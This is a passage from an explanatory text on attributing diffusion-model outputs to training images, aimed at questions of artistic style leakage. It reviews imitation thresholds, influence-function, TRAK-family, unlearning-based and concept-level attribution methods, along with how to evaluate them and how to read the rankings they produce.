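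They instead compared different artists within the same trained model. They chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists, some with no images in the training data and some with tens of thousands. To count an artist's images, they searched the captions for the name and used CSD to discard pictures that didn't show the artist's style. They then generated 1,000 pictures per artist from prompts like "A painting in the style of X" and scored them by their average CSD similarity to the ten most similar training images. They ordered the artists by image count and used a statistical algorithm to find the first point where the average score jumps.

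| Model | Training data | Threshold, classical artists | Threshold, modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B (English) | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B (English) | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 330 | 292 |

The thresholds ranged from about 200 to 700 images, including those from similar tests with faces. Verma and colleagues give standard errors of only two to four images for most of the art thresholds, but these describe the average of 1,000 resamplings. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and classical artists, they also report a margin of 56 images, which better reflects the uncertainty.

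The choice of method matters even more. A 2024 version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, put the same threshold at 112 instead of 304. Among other differences, that version compared the generated pictures with all of an artist's training images, not just the ten most similar.

Comparisons between artists are valid only under three assumptions. The first is that artists are interchangeable, so the result for a painter with 300 images predicts the result for any other painter with 300. The second is that nothing else, including the presence of similar artists, distorts the relation between image count and score. The third is that every image of an artist's work contributes equally to what the model learns. Verma and colleagues tested these assumptions and report that they hold for their data.

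The second assumption is the hardest to accept for styles. The classical artists include both Levitan (1,230 images) and Shishkin (1,472 images), and Frochte showed that CSD often can't tell them apart. A model could get a high Levitan score partly by learning from Shishkin. Fame may also distort the results, because artists with many images online probably have more imitators. The counts also contain errors. Gustav Adolf Mossa has only 19 images under his full name, but 15,850 under "Mossa".

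The checks on the art thresholds are encouraging but small. One art expert rated pictures for 20 artists, half of them above the threshold, and agreed with the threshold's predictions for 95% of the artists. Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on subjects it had never seen and found that it needed about 250 images, which they compare with an estimate of 234. That estimate matches the 2024 version's figure for politicians' faces, since revised to 284, so this check is apparently weak evidence about art.

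Verma and colleagues suggest that the thresholds could support or weaken copyright claims, but they stress that their method estimates a threshold for art styles in general and can't estimate one for Van Gogh in particular. A threshold of 304 therefore wouldn't show that the model can't imitate an artist with 250 images in the training data.

### Where general capability ends

The photographic model could generate images of people, boats and streets before it was trained on any of the 17 artists' works. This general capability, together with about 20 paintings, was enough for a recognisable imitation. But it apparently didn't include Van Gogh's style, since textual inversion failed to recover it. A model trained on almost no art needs examples of a particular style to learn it.

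A model trained on other artists' work may need fewer Van Gogh paintings to reproduce his style, or none. An experimenter could measure this by training one model on photographs and another on photographs plus all art outside Van Gogh's circle of influence, then counting how many of his paintings each needs to reach the same style score. If the first needs 20 and the second needs five, the second model learned part of what it needed from other artists' work. If the second needs none, his style is within its general capability.

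The number of works needed to imitate a style would depend on the training procedure. Ren and colleagues needed about 20, while Verma and colleagues' thresholds are in the hundreds, probably because Ren and colleagues used fine-tuning, which repeats each work many times and assigns the style its own word. A threshold from ordinary training is therefore a poor guide to what someone can do by fine-tuning a finished model on a folder of paintings. On policy, Ren and colleagues likewise conclude that keeping art out of the training data may not be enough to protect a style.

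An artist who falls below the threshold may still have influenced the model. Suppose 50 painters of one school each have 50 images in the training data. The model may be unable to imitate any of them by name, but it can learn what they share from all 2,500 images. That shared look could then appear in pictures whose prompts mention none of them.

Van Gogh is at the other extreme. Verma and colleagues estimate that the training data contain about 213,000 images of his art. If a developer deleted 99% of them at random, about 2,100 would remain, several times the estimated threshold for imitation. A model trained on the remaining data could probably still imitate him, so this ability doesn't depend on any one image or even on most of them, though it might depend on the whole set.

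## Estimates of influence from a trained model

Retraining gives the most direct measure of influence, but few people have the computing power for it. MS COCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs, is tiny compared with LAION, yet leaving out each photograph in turn would take 118,287 training runs. Testing just a few chosen groups can still take thousands. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 ways of picking out influential photographs, for 110 generated pictures and three group sizes, which required 3,960 retrained models.

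Researchers therefore try to predict the results of retraining, using only the finished model and its training images. One family of methods uses gradients, which describe how a model's error responds to small changes in its weights. Another makes the model unlearn a generated picture, then checks which training images the model's error has increased on.

### Influence functions

Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's error when it estimates the noise in noisy versions of a generated picture. The aim is to estimate how much that error would rise if the model had trained without image $i$. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, split this effect into the change in the weights and the change in output per unit of weight:

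$$f(\theta_{-i}) - f(\theta) \approx \nabla f(\theta)^\top(\theta_{-i} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the weights after training without image $i$. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and it is easy to compute from the finished model. The change in the weights is harder to find without retraining.

Each training image pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce the model's error on that image. At the end of training these pulls roughly cancel out. Without image $i$, its pull is missing, and the weights move until the remaining pulls balance again. How far they move depends on how quickly the pulls change as the weights change, which is the information in the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the total training loss. One step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum, gives

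$$\theta_{-i} - \theta \approx H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on image $i$. Putting the two parts together gives the influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

A positive value means that the error on the generated picture would rise without image $i$, so the image helped.

A toy model shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the model has a single weight, its guess at the brightness of any picture, and trains on three pictures with brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the loss for each picture is half the squared error, the weight settles at the mean, 0.5. The brightest picture has a gradient of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the Hessian of the summed loss is 3, so the formula predicts that the weight would fall by 0.13 without that picture, to 0.37. It would actually fall to 0.3, the mean of the other two. The estimated change is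 in the right direction but too small, because the formula uses the Hessian for all three pictures instead of the two that remain.

That error becomes tiny with thousands of training images, but real networks bring other problems. Training may stop before the pulls cancel, and inverting the Hessian can be numerically unstable. The Hessian is also enormous, with more than $10^{15}$ entries for a small diffusion model of 35.7 million weights.

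TRAK, a method first developed for classifiers, makes the calculation manageable by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix $P$. This compresses the gradient to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. TRAK then replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from the compressed gradients. Leaving out a weighting term that matters for classifiers, the score of training image $x_i$ for a generated picture $\hat{x}$ is

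$$\tau_i = \phi(\hat{x})^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i), \qquad \phi(x) = P^\top\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training images. The score is high when the generated picture and the training image pull the weights in similar directions, with less credit for directions that most training images share.

### Following the steps of generation

Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK to diffusion models by attributing each step of generation separately. Later papers call their version Journey-TRAK. At each step, they take the model's current best estimate of the final picture, add noise appropriate to that step, and measure the model's error in predicting the noise. They use the gradient of this error in place of $\nabla f$.

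Attributing steps separately can help because different features settle at different times. In one example, the researchers resumed generation many times from the same partly denoised picture and used a classifier to measure the share of results that showed a horse. This share rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. Once the horse began to emerge, the training images with the highest scores showed horses. After it had settled, the images with the most negative scores showed horses too. The researchers suggest that by then nothing could steer the picture away from a horse, so only images that could change details such as its colour still mattered.

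In the village picture, the layout of the roofs would probably settle well before the brushwork, so scores from late steps might be more informative about Van Gogh's handling of paint. Georgiev and colleagues' method can also restrict attribution to a patch of the picture. That works for a single object but doesn't isolate a style, which usually covers the whole picture.

They tested their scores on models trained on CIFAR-10 and MS COCO. For each of 50 pictures per model, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at step 400 and retrained. They then used the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300. This changed the pictures more than removing the training images that were most similar by CLIP or by pixels. The method took a lot of computation because they averaged the scores over 100 trained models for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MS COCO.

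### The linear datamodeling score

Most papers on gradient methods report a linear datamodeling score, which measures how well the attributions predict the behaviour of retrained models. The experimenter draws random subsets $D^1, \dots, D^M$ of the training set and trains a model on each one. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the images in it, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements:

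$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta(D^m))\big\}_{m=1}^{M},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in D^m}\tau_i\big\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

Suppose a method gives four paintings, A, B, C and D, scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for their contribution to a style. An experimenter then trains models on four pairs of paintings and measures how strongly the style appears.

| Paintings in the subset | Predicted total | Measured style |
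|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.8 |
| B and D | 3 | 0.4 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.3 |

The method ranks the pairs correctly except that it swaps the top two. With rank differences of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the rank correlation is $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$, which papers usually write as 80%. The 61% and 4% given earlier for Shapley values and leave-one-out are also rank correlations.

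Georgiev and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of their data. This took a lot of training, but the same models can be used to test every method and every generated picture.

The score assumes that influence adds up, which isn't true of redundant works like those of the two painters with the same style. Using rank correlation partly reduces this problem, because only the order counts. The score also measures how well a method predicts small variations between random subsets, whereas someone investigating leakage wants to know what happens when particular works are removed from the training data.

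### A choice that theory did not justify

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found by chance that TRAK works better on finished pictures when the ordinary training loss, the obvious choice, is replaced with certain other functions. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the squared size of the model's noise estimate, $\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2$. This function ignores the true noise, so it doesn't measure whether the estimate is right, and the researchers call the choice theoretically unjustified.

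The two gradients are closely related. For each noisy picture, they are

$$\nabla_\theta\lVert\varepsilon_\theta - \varepsilon\rVert^2 = 2(\varepsilon_\theta - \varepsilon)^\top\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta, \qquad \nabla_\theta\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = 2\,\varepsilon_\theta^\top\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta$$

Both gradients contain $\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta$, which describes how the model's estimate changes with each weight. The ordinary loss multiplies this term by the error in the estimate, while D-TRAK multiplies it by the estimate itself. Zheng and colleagues suspect that D-TRAK's version retains more useful information. When they tried blending the two functions in different proportions, the ordinary loss alone gave the worst results.

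Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, offer an explanation. Loss measures how far a model is from the truth, and two models can be equally far from it in different directions. If a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat, a model trained without the cats may generate a dog from the same noise, yet both may have a similar loss. They therefore compare the two models' estimates directly:

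$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big[\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t, t) - \varepsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(\hat{x}_t, t)\rVert^2\big]$$

They estimate this difference with gradients to avoid retraining. In a small check, they regenerated 60 pictures after removing 1,000 random training images. The visible change in a picture correlated at 0.485 with the change in the model's estimates, but at only 0.257 with the change in loss.

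The Diffusion Attribution Score also includes the correction missing from the brightness example. It divides the predicted change by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ measures how strongly image $i$ determines the model's fit to that image. In the example, $h_i$ is 1/3, and dividing the predicted fall of 0.13 by 2/3 gives the actual fall of 0.2.

The table gives linear datamodeling scores, in per cent, for generated pictures. Except for CLIP similarity, the methods averaged over 100 noise levels.

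| Method | CIFAR-2 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.0 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Journey-TRAK | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| TRAK | 15.9 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | 25.7 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 30.7 | 32.3 | 32.8 |

Journey-TRAK is at a disadvantage here because Georgiev and colleagues designed it for individual steps rather than finished pictures. CLIP similarity does poorly, which is more evidence that resemblance is a weak guide to influence. Even the best score, about 33%, leaves most of the variation in ranking unexplained. The Diffusion Attribution Score is also judged by how well it predicts the training loss, which Lin and colleagues consider a poor measure of how a picture changes.

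Both ArtBench columns come from Stable Diffusion with a small adapter trained on 5,000 or 12,500 paintings, using prompts such as "a romanticism painting". The scores rank only those paintings and do not measure the influence of the hundreds of millions of pictures that Stable Diffusion was already trained on, some of which may well have been by the same painters.

Zheng and colleagues also removed the 1,000 highest-ranked images and retrained the model. For the smaller ArtBench set, the median CLIP similarity between the original and regenerated pictures was 0.769 with D-TRAK's ranking and 0.840 with TRAK's. Removing the images D-TRAK ranked highest therefore changed the pictures more, but 1,000 images were a fifth of the training set.

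### Unlearning the generated picture

A more literal way to imitate retraining is to make the finished model unlearn a training image, then check how well it still handles the generated picture. Doing this for every training image would be slow. In mirrored unlearning, the experimenter instead makes the model unlearn the generated picture once, then checks which training images it handles worse.

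The influence function suggests why mirrored unlearning might work. When $f$ is the loss on the generated picture, the formula contains one gradient for that picture and one for the training image, with the inverse Hessian between them. Swapping the two gradients gives the same number. So, to a first approximation, unlearning the training image damages the generated picture as much as unlearning the generated picture damages the training image. This symmetry holds only for small changes, and the generated picture was never in the training set, so the evidence that mirrored unlearning tracks real influence is mainly experimental.

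Wang and colleagues' 2024 method, attribution by unlearning (AbU), changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat{z}, \theta)$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the generated picture with its prompt, $N$ is the number of training images and $\alpha$ sets the step size. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the model's handling of the training images depends on each weight. Dividing by it protects the weights that matter to everything else. The method changes only some of the cross-attention weights. A training image's score is the rise in its loss after the unlearning.

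The protection was essential, because when the researchers increased the loss on the generated picture without it, the training images whose loss rose most were no more influential than random ones.

A test of AbU on MS COCO involved removing the photographs it ranked highest for a generated picture, retraining the model from scratch, and generating the picture again from the same prompt and noise. Removing AbU's top 4,000 photographs, about 3.4% of the collection, raised the loss on the original generated picture by 0.0098. The increase was 0.0096 with D-TRAK's choices, 0.0081 with the photographs that looked most similar according to DINO, a general-purpose image network, and 0.0035 with random ones.

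AbU had less of an advantage on other measures. The regenerated pictures had an average CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.64 with AbU, 0.64 with D-TRAK and 0.63 with DINO, against 0.79 for random removal. Removing D-TRAK's choices changed the pictures most by pixel distance. So an embedding computed without using the model can find influential photographs about as well as a compute-heavy method, at least when thousands of them are removed.

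### MUCS

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, improved both halves of the procedure. Their method, MUCS, starts with a copy of the trained model and keeps training it on the original data while increasing its loss on the generated picture. If $F_1$ is the original model and $F_2$ is the copy, training minimises

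$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MUCS}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z, \sigma, n, F_2)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(L(\hat{z}, \sigma, n, F_2),\, L_{\mathrm{null}}\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is a training image, $\hat{z}$ is the generated picture, and $\sigma$ and $n$ are the level and pattern of the noise. The first term preserves what the model knows about its training images. The second drives up the loss on the generated picture, and the researchers set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.2.

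$L_{\mathrm{null}}$ is the average loss of an untrained network with random weights. Capping the second term at this value removes any benefit from making the copy perform worse than an untrained network. Unlearning stops once the loss on the generated picture reaches 95% of $L_{\mathrm{null}}$, so pictures that are harder to unlearn get more steps.

To score training image $z_i$, MUCS compares the losses of the two models under the same noise. If these are $L_1$ for the original and $L_2$ for the copy, the score is

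$$a_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{(\sigma_j, n_j) \in \mathcal{N}} \frac{L_2(z_i, \sigma_j, n_j) - L_1(z_i, \sigma_j, n_j)}{|L_2(z_i, \sigma_j, n_j)| + |L_1(z_i, \sigma_j, n_j)| + \epsilon}$$

with a set $\mathcal{N}$ of 100 pairs of noise level and pattern, and a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero. The denominator puts changes in proportion. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. Every training image gets the same 100 pairs, because loss varies so much with the noise that different draws could swamp the effect of unlearning. This detail mattered more than any other the researchers tested. Using different noise for each measurement lowered the method's accuracy on MS COCO by 19%.

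MUCS scores leave out the last 30% of the noise levels in the generation schedule, because the final steps affect only small details and textures. This helps to find the sources of a composition, but it makes MUCS less suited to brushwork, since those details may make up a painting's style.

### Removing the top-ranked images and retraining

Serrà and colleagues reject the linear datamodeling score. They evaluate methods only by removing training images and retraining the model. They generated 20 pictures, removed the 2% of training images that ranked highest for each (up to 40% of the data in total), and trained a new model on the rest. They repeated this six times and compared each original picture with its regenerated version using four measures of similarity.

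For comparison, they also retrained the model from scratch without a random 40% of the data. With the same starting noise, the new model's pictures were very similar to the originals. This agrees with attribution decay, and averaging can't be the cause because no ensemble was involved. The similarity also makes the test workable, because if random removal changed the pictures a lot, the effect of a targeted removal would be hard to distinguish.

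The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the four measures of similarity, and the computing time per picture on one graphics processor. The AUC is the probability that a picture changes more after a method's removals than another picture does after random removals, so 0.5 means the method is no better than chance.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO | Minutes per picture, ArtBench-10 |
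|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbU | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 38.1 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.1 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 | 36.0 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 40.8 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 24.2 |

MUCS did best on all three collections. Its lead was smallest on MS COCO, where CLIP similarity was about as good as the gradient methods. When the researchers measured the change in MS COCO pictures by CLIP alone, choosing which images to remove by CLIP similarity scored higher than MUCS (0.764 to 0.715). The best method can therefore depend on the measure, and none of the four measures isolates style. Combining the rankings of MUCS and several other methods raised the average on MS COCO to 0.801 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 0.834.

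The near-random result for AbU conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that it was among the best methods on MS COCO. Serrà and colleagues used a different network and tuned AbU's settings only on CIFAR-10, which may have worsened its result. AbU's lists for different pictures also overlapped heavily, so the test removed fewer images in total for AbU than for the other methods. Until someone reconciles the two studies, there is little reason to trust AbU's ranking for a new model without a removal test on that model.

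The ArtBench images in this test are 64 by 64 pixels, too small to show much brushwork. A painting can still change a lot at that size if its composition or palette changes, so the AUC of 0.843 is evidence about whole pictures but little evidence about brushwork.

### Why removing a group can work

Serrà and colleagues' success is consistent with Dai and Gifford's finding that no single image or artist mattered much in large training sets, because Serrà and colleagues removed many images at once. They removed 2% of ArtBench-10's 50,000 training images, or 1,000 images, chosen because they all affect the same picture. This empties the region of the training data around that picture, so a model trained on the rest has to produce something else.

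Suppose a feature appears in a picture with strength $n/(n+10)$, where $n$ is the number of training images that show it. With 1,000 such images, the strength is 0.990. Removing one lowers it by about 0.00001, which no experiment would detect. Removing a random 40% of the training set leaves about 600 such images, and the strength is still 0.984. Removing 990 of the 1,000 images cuts the strength to 0.5, although those 990 may be only a small share of the training set.

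The 990 single-image influences add up to a predicted fall of about 0.01, but the true fall is 0.49. A method can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a group and still pass the removal test, as long as it ranks the relevant images above the others. The test is good evidence that the group mattered, but not that any particular image was necessary.

The methods also score images individually and select the highest scorers, which may not be the most influential group. If two sets of images can each supply the same feature, removing half of each set may leave the feature intact, while removing both sets would eliminate it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor competing ones capture such interactions. The methods also don't select images by artist. A thousand selected images might include three paintings by Van Gogh and 997 by other people, so a successful removal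 would provide little evidence of his influence.

### Faster estimates

A service crediting artists for every generated picture couldn't spend half an hour on each. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding to reproduce the rankings of a slow method, so that influential images can be found by similarity search. They ran an improved version of AbU on 5,000 pictures generated by the MS COCO model, ranking 10,000 likely training images for each. They then trained a small network to adjust a combination of DINO image embeddings and CLIP text embeddings so that the most influential images were closest to the generated picture.

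A search takes 18.7 milliseconds with the fast method and 2.28 hours with the slow one, while generating the picture takes 21.5 seconds. The fast method keeps most of the slow method's accuracy. Removing the top 500 photographs and retraining raised the loss by 0.0053 with the fast method and 0.0058 with the slow one, compared with 0.0049 using the same embeddings unadjusted and 0.0035 when photographs were removed at random.

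The researchers then applied the approach to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they couldn't afford to retrain it, so they tested only whether the embedding predicted the slow method's ranking of 100,000 candidates per picture. A good result on this test shows that the fast method imitates the slow one, but the slow one may itself be wrong about a model that size. Text mattered much more than it had for MS COCO, and embeddings of images alone did poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that on Stable Diffusion the slow method's rankings tend to follow how similar the captions are. For paintings, that could favour works whose captions resemble the prompt over works that share the style but have different captions.

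Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) returned to using gradients in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. The "score" of a noisy picture is the direction in which it should change to become more probable, and it can be computed from a diffusion model's noise estimates. Liu and colleagues define the influence of image $i$ as the average squared difference between the scores from a model trained on all the images and a model trained without $i$, measured on noisy versions of the generated picture. This is close to the quantity that the Diffusion Attribution Score estimates, but it also applies to newer kinds of diffusion model.

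They estimate it with a gradient method, TID, that uses the same noise for the generated picture and every training image. They then train a fast embedding, TIDE, from the diffusion model's internal activations. Their removal tests resemble those for MUCS, with these average AUCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
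| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TIDE roughly matches MUCS and takes milliseconds per picture, making it about 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than TID. Its embedding is specific to one model and training set, so a developer would have to train a new one for each model.

When Liu and colleagues used the ordinary training loss in TID, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 9.3%, but with D-TRAK's squared estimate, it fell by only 2.5%. D-TRAK's odd choice therefore seems to have worked because it came closer to measuring what the model generates. Adding the correction from the brightness example, along with a related term for the leftover error, changed accuracy by just 0.3%. They caution that scores like theirs do not by themselves establish copying or a right to payment.

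### Attribution for style alone

All these methods estimate influence on a whole picture. For the village at night, the highest-ranked images might be photographs of villages, which account for the roofs and windows but not the swirls. An artist who asks whether their style leaked needs a ranking of training images by their influence on style alone.

Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper includes some encouraging evidence on style. They used Attribution by Customization, the benchmark of models fine-tuned on known exemplars, with ten models tuned on objects and ten on artists' styles. For 400 generated pictures, they tested how well each method retrieved the exemplars from among 100,000 LAION images. AbU did about as well as embeddings tuned for the benchmark on the object models, and much better on the style models, where the embeddings sometimes retrieved pictures that matched the subject instead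 of the style. But the fine-tuning had made the exemplars unusually influential, and AbU still ranked images by their effect on the whole picture, not on its style alone.

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, replace the whole picture with a single concept, such as a character, an object or a style. They define the presence of concept $c$ in a model as

$$p_\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_{\mathrm{sample}}}\big[p(c \mid x_0)\big]$$

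where $p(c \mid x_0)$ is the probability that picture $x_0$ shows the concept. If $p_{\mathrm{sample}}$ covers everything the model generates, the result is global attribution, which ranks training images by their effect on the concept in general. If it contains only one picture, the result is local attribution. For the concept "dog" in a picture of something like a bulldog, local attribution retrieved bulldogs, while global attribution retrieved dogs more generally.

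This has the same form as the presence of a style, $F_W(\theta)$, in the definition of leakage. If the prompts are neutral and the concept is a style, global attribution would estimate how much each training work contributes to the style appearing unrequested.

To isolate a concept, Concept-TRAK compares the model's noise estimates for two prompts that differ only in that concept. For Van Gogh's style, these could be $c$, "a village at night in the style of Van Gogh", and $c_-$, "a village at night". Where the estimates agree, for example about the position of the roofs, the difference is zero and has no effect on the ranking. The method uses the loss

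$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{concept}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t; c) + \lambda_c\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-)\big)\big] - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t; c)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where "sg" means that the calculation treats the expression in brackets as a fixed target. The target is the model's present estimate pushed a little further towards the concept. The gradient is

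$$-2\lambda_c\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-)\big)^\top\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta(x_t; c)$$

averaged over noisy pictures. TRAK multiplies $\nabla_\theta\varepsilon_\theta$ by the model's error and D-TRAK by its whole estimate, whereas Concept-TRAK multiplies it by the part of the estimate that comes from the concept.

The gradient of a similar loss for each training image gives the change in weights that would push generated pictures towards that image. An influence function combines this gradient with the concept's gradient to produce the final score. A painting scores highly if learning to generate it would change the weights in a similar way to learning to generate the concept.

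Park and colleagues report that Concept-TRAK greatly outperformed earlier methods on a synthetic dataset and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, especially for combinations of concepts absent from the training data. It also beat earlier methods at finding the exemplars in Attribution by Customization. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, ordinary TRAK retrieved other pencil drawings, while Concept-TRAK retrieved pictures of the character. Concept-TRAK was applied to ordinary text-to-image prompts only in case studies, so the benchmark evidence comes from controlled datasets and fine-tuned models.

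Using the method to find a leaked style would also be difficult with some models, because the pair of prompts has to produce a difference and these models hardly respond to artists' names. If "in the style of Van Gogh" changes nothing, the difference is close to zero and the ranking is mostly noise, even if his style appears in every picture of a village the model makes.

### Weighting different parts of the network

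Another way to separate style from subject is to learn how much each part of the network should count. A gradient score is a sum of contributions from different layers, and a weighted version is

$$\tau_i = \sum_l w_l\,\big\langle g_l(\hat{z}),\, g_l(z_i)\big\rangle$$

where $g_l$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $l$, after any correction for the Hessian, and $w_l$ is a learned weight. If some layers mainly affect texture and colour and others mainly affect objects, one set of weights can rank the sources of a picture's style, another its subject and a third its background.

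Suppose a photograph of a village scores 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in another, while a Van Gogh still life scores 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, the photograph ranks higher, with a total of 1.0 to the still life's 0.8. If the weights for style are 0.2 and 1, the still life ranks higher, with 0.64 to 0.28. The gradients are the same for both, so once a researcher has computed them, producing separate rankings takes little extra computation.

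Indirect evidence suggests that the choice of layers matters. AbU worked better when it changed only some of the cross-attention weights than when it changed the whole network. For MUCS, changing more of the network than usual lowered accuracy on MS COCO by 3.3%. Neither result shows that particular layers handle style, though, and if a layer affects both brushwork and subject, giving it more or less weight can't separate the two.

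Learning the weights also requires examples. Fine-tuned models can supply them, since the experimenter knows which images taught the style and which taught the subject, but the best weights for a style learned from ten images may be wrong for one learned from thousands. A stricter test would remove the works that rank highest for style, retrain the model, and compare style scores on neutral prompts. If the ranking is accurate, removing those works should weaken the style without making the model worse at depicting subjects such as villages.

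## How to read a ranking of influence

Almost every method described so far can produce a ranked list of artists or works. The lists look alike, but they may rank artists by resemblance to an output, by the estimated effect of removing their works, or by how often their styles appear unprompted.

### Three rankings of the same artists

Suppose a model trained on three painters, Adler, Brandt and Costa, among many others, and has produced another picture of a village at night. An auditor gets these results:

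| Painter | Style similarity to the picture | Estimated change in the picture without the painter's works | Share of neutral-prompt pictures that show the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 0.62 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Brandt | 0.48 | 0.06 | 2% |
| Costa | 0.41 | 0.03 | 14% |

Adler paints skies in thick swirls, but so do forty other painters in the training set. The picture looks more like an Adler than a Brandt or a Costa, yet the model would have made nearly the same sky without Adler's works. Brandt is the only painter who shows lamplight on wet roofs. The picture has that light, so it depends more on Brandt's works than on the others', even though it doesn't look much like a Brandt. Costa's hazy greens are close to the model's default look, which appears in its pictures of both villages and car parks.

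Each painter comes first in one column and last in another. The similarity scores help explain why the picture looks familiar, while the removal estimates indicate whose absence would have changed it most. The shares for neutral prompts describe the model's general tendencies rather than this picture. The Influence Ledger in *The Silent Brush* is a ranking of this last kind.

None of the columns measures style leakage, because the neutral prompts ran only on the full model. Brandt's style may have leaked more than Costa's, although it appears far less often.

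### What a rank leaves out

Some artist always ranks first, even if none had a noticeable influence on the picture. If removing the three highest-ranked artists one at a time changes a picture by 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001, the first has three times the influence of the third, but no viewer would notice any of the changes. As Dai told The Art Newspaper (2026), if an output hardly changes without a piece of data, "you can't attribute it to that piece of data".

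A ranking needs to show the size of each score, and readers need to know how large the top score would be by chance. Suppose none of 1,000 artists has any influence, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.032, so a top score of 0.03 would be no evidence of influence. The same score for an artist chosen in advance, however, would be three standard deviations from zero.

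A researcher using gradient methods can estimate this chance level by scoring works the model never trained on. These works can't have influenced the output, so any influence the method assigns to them is error. In a removal experiment, the researcher compares removing the artist's works with removing the same number of randomly chosen works.

Repeating the training also changes the scores. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence scores for the same data are inconsistent across random seeds, and proposes a hypothesis test for influence that accounts for the randomness of training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes noise caused by retraining from noise caused by the attribution method itself, for example by TRAK's random matrix. Researchers often average a method's scores over several runs, but this reduces only the method's own noise.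 Testing more pictures on the same retrained model doesn't fully remove the retraining noise, because that model's quirks affect the results for all of them.

For example, suppose Adler's true influence is 0.05 and Brandt's is 0.04, and each estimate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, a single run will rank Brandt ahead about 36% of the time. Averaging 25 runs reduces this to about 4%.

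Redundant items are especially hard to rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns input features, the measurements a model uses to make a prediction, but its results suggest what can happen with interchangeable painters. Across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order, and the least stable pair swapped places about half the time. If the order of two painters is similarly unstable, a published ranking should report a tie.

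Ranking groups of training examples instead of single examples may make a ranking slightly more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models for tabular data that had trained on synthetic tasks. Combining the scores of tasks generated by the same mechanism raised the stability of rankings across seeds and checkpoints from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK and from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions. The paper also points out that two methods can each be stable and still disagree with each other, so consistent results from one method don't show that it is right.

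### Totals, averages and groups

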